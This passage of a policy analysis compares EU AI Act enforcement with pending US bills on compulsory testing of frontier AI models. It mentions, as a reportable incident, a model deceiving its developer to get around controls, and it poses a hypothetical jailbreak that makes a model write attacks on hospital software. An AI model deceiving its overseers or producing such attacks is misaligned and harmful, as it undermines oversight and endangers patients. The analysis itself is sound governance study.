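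The Commission is right about the law. Meta has refused to sign the code for well over a year, and there is no public sign that it has been penalised, but this is weak evidence because the Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months. The code works as a strong default, much as NIST's framework would have done under Colorado's repealed law. Better evidence would be a case in which the Commission had to accept or reject a developer's method that clearly differed from the code, but no such case is public.

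### Is enforcement too weak?

Other critics think the Commission is too cautious. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice". It uses its formal powers when these dialogues are not enough. In November, a group of campaigners and researchers asked EU leaders to make full use of those powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own reports, and they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

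The office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that its evaluation unit had 36 people. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 145 staff in total, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. If more than 30 developers received requests in August, the safety team had about one person per developer. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

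The record so far is better than critics feared in one respect. The AI Office sent formal requests within a month of getting its powers, and it asked more questions when it found OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents inadequate. But the objection about self-reporting still stands, because a request for information produces another account written by the developer, and the office can check that account against the model only by conducting an evaluation. Article 92 allows this, but the office has not decided to do it and may also lack the staff to do it well.

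American pressure could affect that decision. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. That fine is some evidence that the Commission is willing to penalise a large American company. Fining OpenAI or Anthropic would be legally riskier, because the Commission would be applying untested rules to incidents that may fall under the research exemption.

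## Bills in Congress to make findings binding

No US agency has the European Commission's power to demand an AI model for testing and restrict it if the results are bad. By 5 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several ways to create such a power. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would make testing compulsory for the most advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the mildest of the main proposals, would only write the US centre into law. None of the four has become law, and all unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

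### A statute for the US centre

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would rename the office again, giving the Commerce Secretary 60 days after enactment to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" (House Science Committee, 2026). The secretary would then need a new statute to close the centre.

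Developers would have no new duties. Testing would stay voluntary, so a company could still refuse a test or ignore the result.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Congress would still have to provide the $20 million in its annual spending laws, because the bill only permits the spending.

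Another House proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the centre to track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

### Three bills with compulsory testing

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three stronger bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who tests a model and whether it needs permission before release.

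The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to audit developers. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version in July. It required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits and report serious incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Developers faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Trahan released a summary of a revised version in November. That version has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

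Between the June draft and the July bill, the sponsors changed how a dangerous model could be stopped. The draft let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The July bill let the government itself suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. This is faster, but a developer would probably get a court hearing only after the suspension had begun.

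Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it would rely on independent verifiers. Today, a developer that releases a model against officials' wishes breaks no law unless officials have used another power, such as export controls. Hashim and colleagues therefore understate the change when they write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

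The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Internal use matters because a company can use a new model in its own research long before customers see it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

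The draft would also let the US centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

| Question | AI Security and Innovation Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The US centre | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
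| Is testing compulsory? | No | Yes, for the most advanced models | Yes, for the most advanced models | Yes, for the most advanced models |
| Must the developer answer a finding? | No | Not to meet a federal safety standard, but the regulator could intervene | In practice, if the finding holds up approval | Yes, if the model fails a standard |
| Who can block a release? | Nobody | The new regulator's department | The licensing authority, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
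| What is the penalty? | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version | At least the loss of permission to release | Civil penalties, and liability for some harm to others |
| Where can the developer appeal? | There is no order to appeal | Federal court | Federal court | Federal court |
| When would it take effect? | Centre established within 60 days | Main rules due within 180 days in the July version | Once a licensing system exists | Emergency powers almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |

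The entries on appeals assume that Congress would keep the usual court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress removed that review for most export controls. Under it, a court could suspend a decision while hearing the case. Any of the bills could add an internal appeal before court review or limit what judges may review, and these rules could matter more than the size of the fine to a company with a finished model.

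### One failed test under five sets of rules

Suppose Congress passed each bill in early 2027, and a developer plans to release a model on 15 March 2029. On 1 March, a tester reports that a simple jailbreak makes the model write working attacks on software that hospitals use. The developer believes its monitoring would catch attackers and wants to release on time.

Under current law, the developer can go ahead. Officials might ask it to wait, as they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, or the Commerce Department might restrict foreign access on disputed legal grounds. Neither step would directly require a repair.

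The legal result is the same under the AI Security and Innovation Act. A better-funded centre might have enough staff to test a repair before 15 March, but it would do so only if the developer wanted the test.

Under the **FRONTIER Act**, a private verifier would find the flaw. There is no federal safety standard for the model to fail, so it would go on sale unless the government suspended it within two weeks. A developer that defied a suspension for ten days could owe $10 million for a single violation at the July bill's rate. At that rate, the penalty would take almost two years to reach the €600 million that the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

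Under the MONITOR Act, the model stays off the market until the developer has approval. If officials are still arguing about the finding on 15 March, the delay hurts the developer, whereas under FRONTIER it would help.

Under the **SAFE AI Act**, the government's own evaluators would probably have found the flaw before employees began using the model. If a federal standard covers this kind of misuse, the developer would have to meet it, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release.

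The last result would be less certain during the draft's first 18 months, when the secretary would have little more than the emergency power. That power is meant to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as Jacobs puts it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A developer could argue that a model nobody outside the company can use is not an immediate danger. The draft's liability rule might not help a hospital either. It covers unintended actions that models take against third parties, but from the criminal's point of view, a model that produces an attack on request has done what was intended. The hospital might have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

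### A duty to respond

Congress could also impose a duty to respond, which falls between voluntary testing and a power to block releases. A developer would have to answer a finding in writing but could still reject it. The best-known American example of such a duty is in transport.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, train collisions and other accidents. It recommends safety changes but cannot order any. Under section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must say within 90 days whether the department will adopt all, part or none of each recommendation addressed to it. The secretary must also give a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. The public can read the recommendations and the answers.

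Over the years, recipients have accepted a little more than 80% of the NTSB's recommendations, an impressive record for an agency that cannot enforce them. But this figure does not show how much the duty to respond contributes, because it includes recipients that have no such duty, and because investigators may avoid recommending changes they expect recipients to reject.

Acceptance can also take decades. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB called for technology that could stop a train automatically if its crew made a mistake. Congress did not require such systems on many lines until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

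Unlike the secretary, airlines and aircraft manufacturers are not required by section 1135 to answer. The NTSB asks companies to reply anyway and publishes its ratings of their responses. Companies also know that a regulator may act if they do nothing. If a manufacturer ignored a recommendation to replace a faulty part, the Federal Aviation Administration could order airlines to replace it before the aircraft flew again. No American regulator clearly has similar power over AI developers, so a developer that ignored a recommendation would risk less.

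A literal copy of section 1135 would therefore require the Commerce Secretary, not the developer, to respond to the US centre's findings. Even this would have been useful in June 2026, because Howard Lutnick would have had to explain in writing how the centre's tests of Anthropic's models affected his export order, assuming the centre had made a recommendation.

To cover developers, Congress would have to name them in the statute, much as the British rule on air accidents applies to anyone who receives a recommendation. The statute would also need a shorter deadline. In the hospital example, a developer with 90 days to answer could wait until 30 May, eleven weeks after releasing the model. A better rule might require an answer before release, or within a few days if the model was already on sale.

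Such a duty would not stop a developer willing to defend a bad decision in public, but it would create a record of what the company knew and why it went ahead. Customers, courts and other agencies could use that record. The duty would also require few government resources, since officials would not have to decide whether each answer was right.

### Moving the work out of NIST

The FRONTIER Act would put its regulator outside NIST. The July version gave the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have the same rank as NIST's director. The SAFE AI Act would give regulatory powers to the US centre, so the centre could hardly remain an ordinary part of NIST, which is a non-regulatory agency.

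As in Britain, one reason to keep testing and enforcement apart is that developers may be less open with an office that can punish them. If NIST began issuing orders, companies that work with it on encryption or cybersecurity might become more guarded too. A separate regulator could also give AI its full attention. But it would need many of the centre's few experts, and NIST could lose them.

Moving the office would not make it independent of the White House. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the July bill's definitions created the under secretary, who "shall be appointed by the Secretary". The Senate would not hold a confirmation hearing, and secretaries can usually dismiss the officials they appoint. Collin Burns, whom the White House removed after four days as the centre's director, would have had no more protection in this post. A fixed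 term would protect the under secretary more than moving the office would.

### Speed and expertise

Opponents of detailed rules say AI changes too fast for legislation. This objection is strongest against the SAFE draft. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, most of its rules would apply only from September 2028. The FRONTIER Act's main rules would be due by late August 2027 if its July deadlines remained unchanged.

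Supporters reply that Congress does not have to write the tests into the statute. In *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which favours independent verifiers, argues that "freezing" rules in place would fail and that a competitive market of verifiers could adapt. Fathom is promoting its own idea, but the general point is sound, because a statute can require a cyber test and leave its contents to people who update it every few months. That flexibility does not justify an 18-month wait for the regulator to begin.

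The objection that the government lacks the people to do the work is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, warns that a requirement to pass a test before release binds only "in proportion to" the US centre's capacity to test. A shortage of experts could delay safe models under a licensing law, or let dangerous ones through under a law like FRONTIER, where a model goes on sale unless a regulator intervenes.

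The Washington Examiner article defends private verifiers by arguing that many of the necessary tests do not exist yet, so more money for the centre would not be enough, but somebody has to invent those tests in either case. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five leading developers and that government testing could be faster than building a new private industry. For so few companies, the SAFE draft's approach looks more practical, provided that Congress funds it. The $20 million a year in Obernolte's bill would not pay for much testing.

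### Capture by the industry

Private verifiers have a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them, because a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. The July FRONTIER Act called for rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding, and would let the government withdraw their licences. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would check verifiers' independence every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. These precautions are sensible, but having the regulator assign verifiers to companies would address the conflict more directly.

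Government evaluators can also become too friendly with companies, especially if they work in the same building. Bank examiners have worked inside large American banks for decades. In 2009, a review by Columbia University professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the New York Fed's supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

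Companies can also influence the law. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthropic said that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The leak gave critics a chance to object before any lawmaker had introduced the bill. Lawmakers can still reasonably ask developers how a test would work in practice, since few other people know.

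### Free speech

A law requiring approval before release raises a harder constitutional question than a government request does. If releasing a model counts as speech, such a law resembles the film censorship that the Supreme Court considered in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a state board before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him. The Court reversed the conviction because an exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to go to court, and nothing guaranteed a quick decision there. The Court required a censor to decide promptly, go to court itself to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the First Amendment did not protect the film.

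Even if releasing a model is speech, the government could argue that a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's computers has nothing to do with the model's opinions, and judges usually allow more regulation when it doesn't target opinions. This argument is fairly strong for cyber and biological tests, but it would fail if a regulator began to test for political bias. The MONITOR Act would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it set a short deadline for decisions and provided a fast appeal. Developers would benefit from both even if the First Amendment did not require them.

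A developer could also object that a duty to respond forces it to speak. That objection looks weaker, since federal law already requires companies to report many facts about their products' safety.

### Secrecy

Publishing a finding can help criminals repeat the attack, but keeping it secret prevents customers from protecting themselves and outsiders from checking the decision. The federal framework for reviewing new models is unpublished, so it has the problems of secrecy. A statute could require the regulator to publish that a model failed, the kind of risk, and the developer's response, but to withhold the attack method until a fix was ready. OpenAI's account of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent shows that a company can usefully describe a serious failure after fixing it.

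Employees are another check on secret reports. The July FRONTIER Act required developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours but did not protect whistleblowers, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. An engineer who knew the company had left a bad result out of its report would have had to rely on other laws for protection.

### Where the bills stand

| Proposal | Status on 5 December 2026 |
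|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved by the House Science Committee on 25 June; no floor vote reported |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Sent to House committees on 23 July; no vote reported |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Summary released on 19 November |
| MONITOR Act | Announced for introduction in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft |
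| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for mandatory review | Stopped by one senator's objection on 29 September |

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in mid-September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. A senator objected on the same day that President Trump signed the voluntary accord with six companies. The objection did not defeat the bill, but its sponsors then needed floor time and, in practice, 60 votes to end debate.

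Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The three newer proposals leave stronger state laws in place. The July FRONTIER Act would have displaced new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for advanced models. One of its supporters, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, wanted state laws to stay in force at least until the federal replacements were ready.

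In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty of passing AI legislation to Trump's opposition to regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor.

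The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in January. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the new Congress, which should make hearings and committee votes easier to get. Democrats would still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or many more Republican votes to override his veto.
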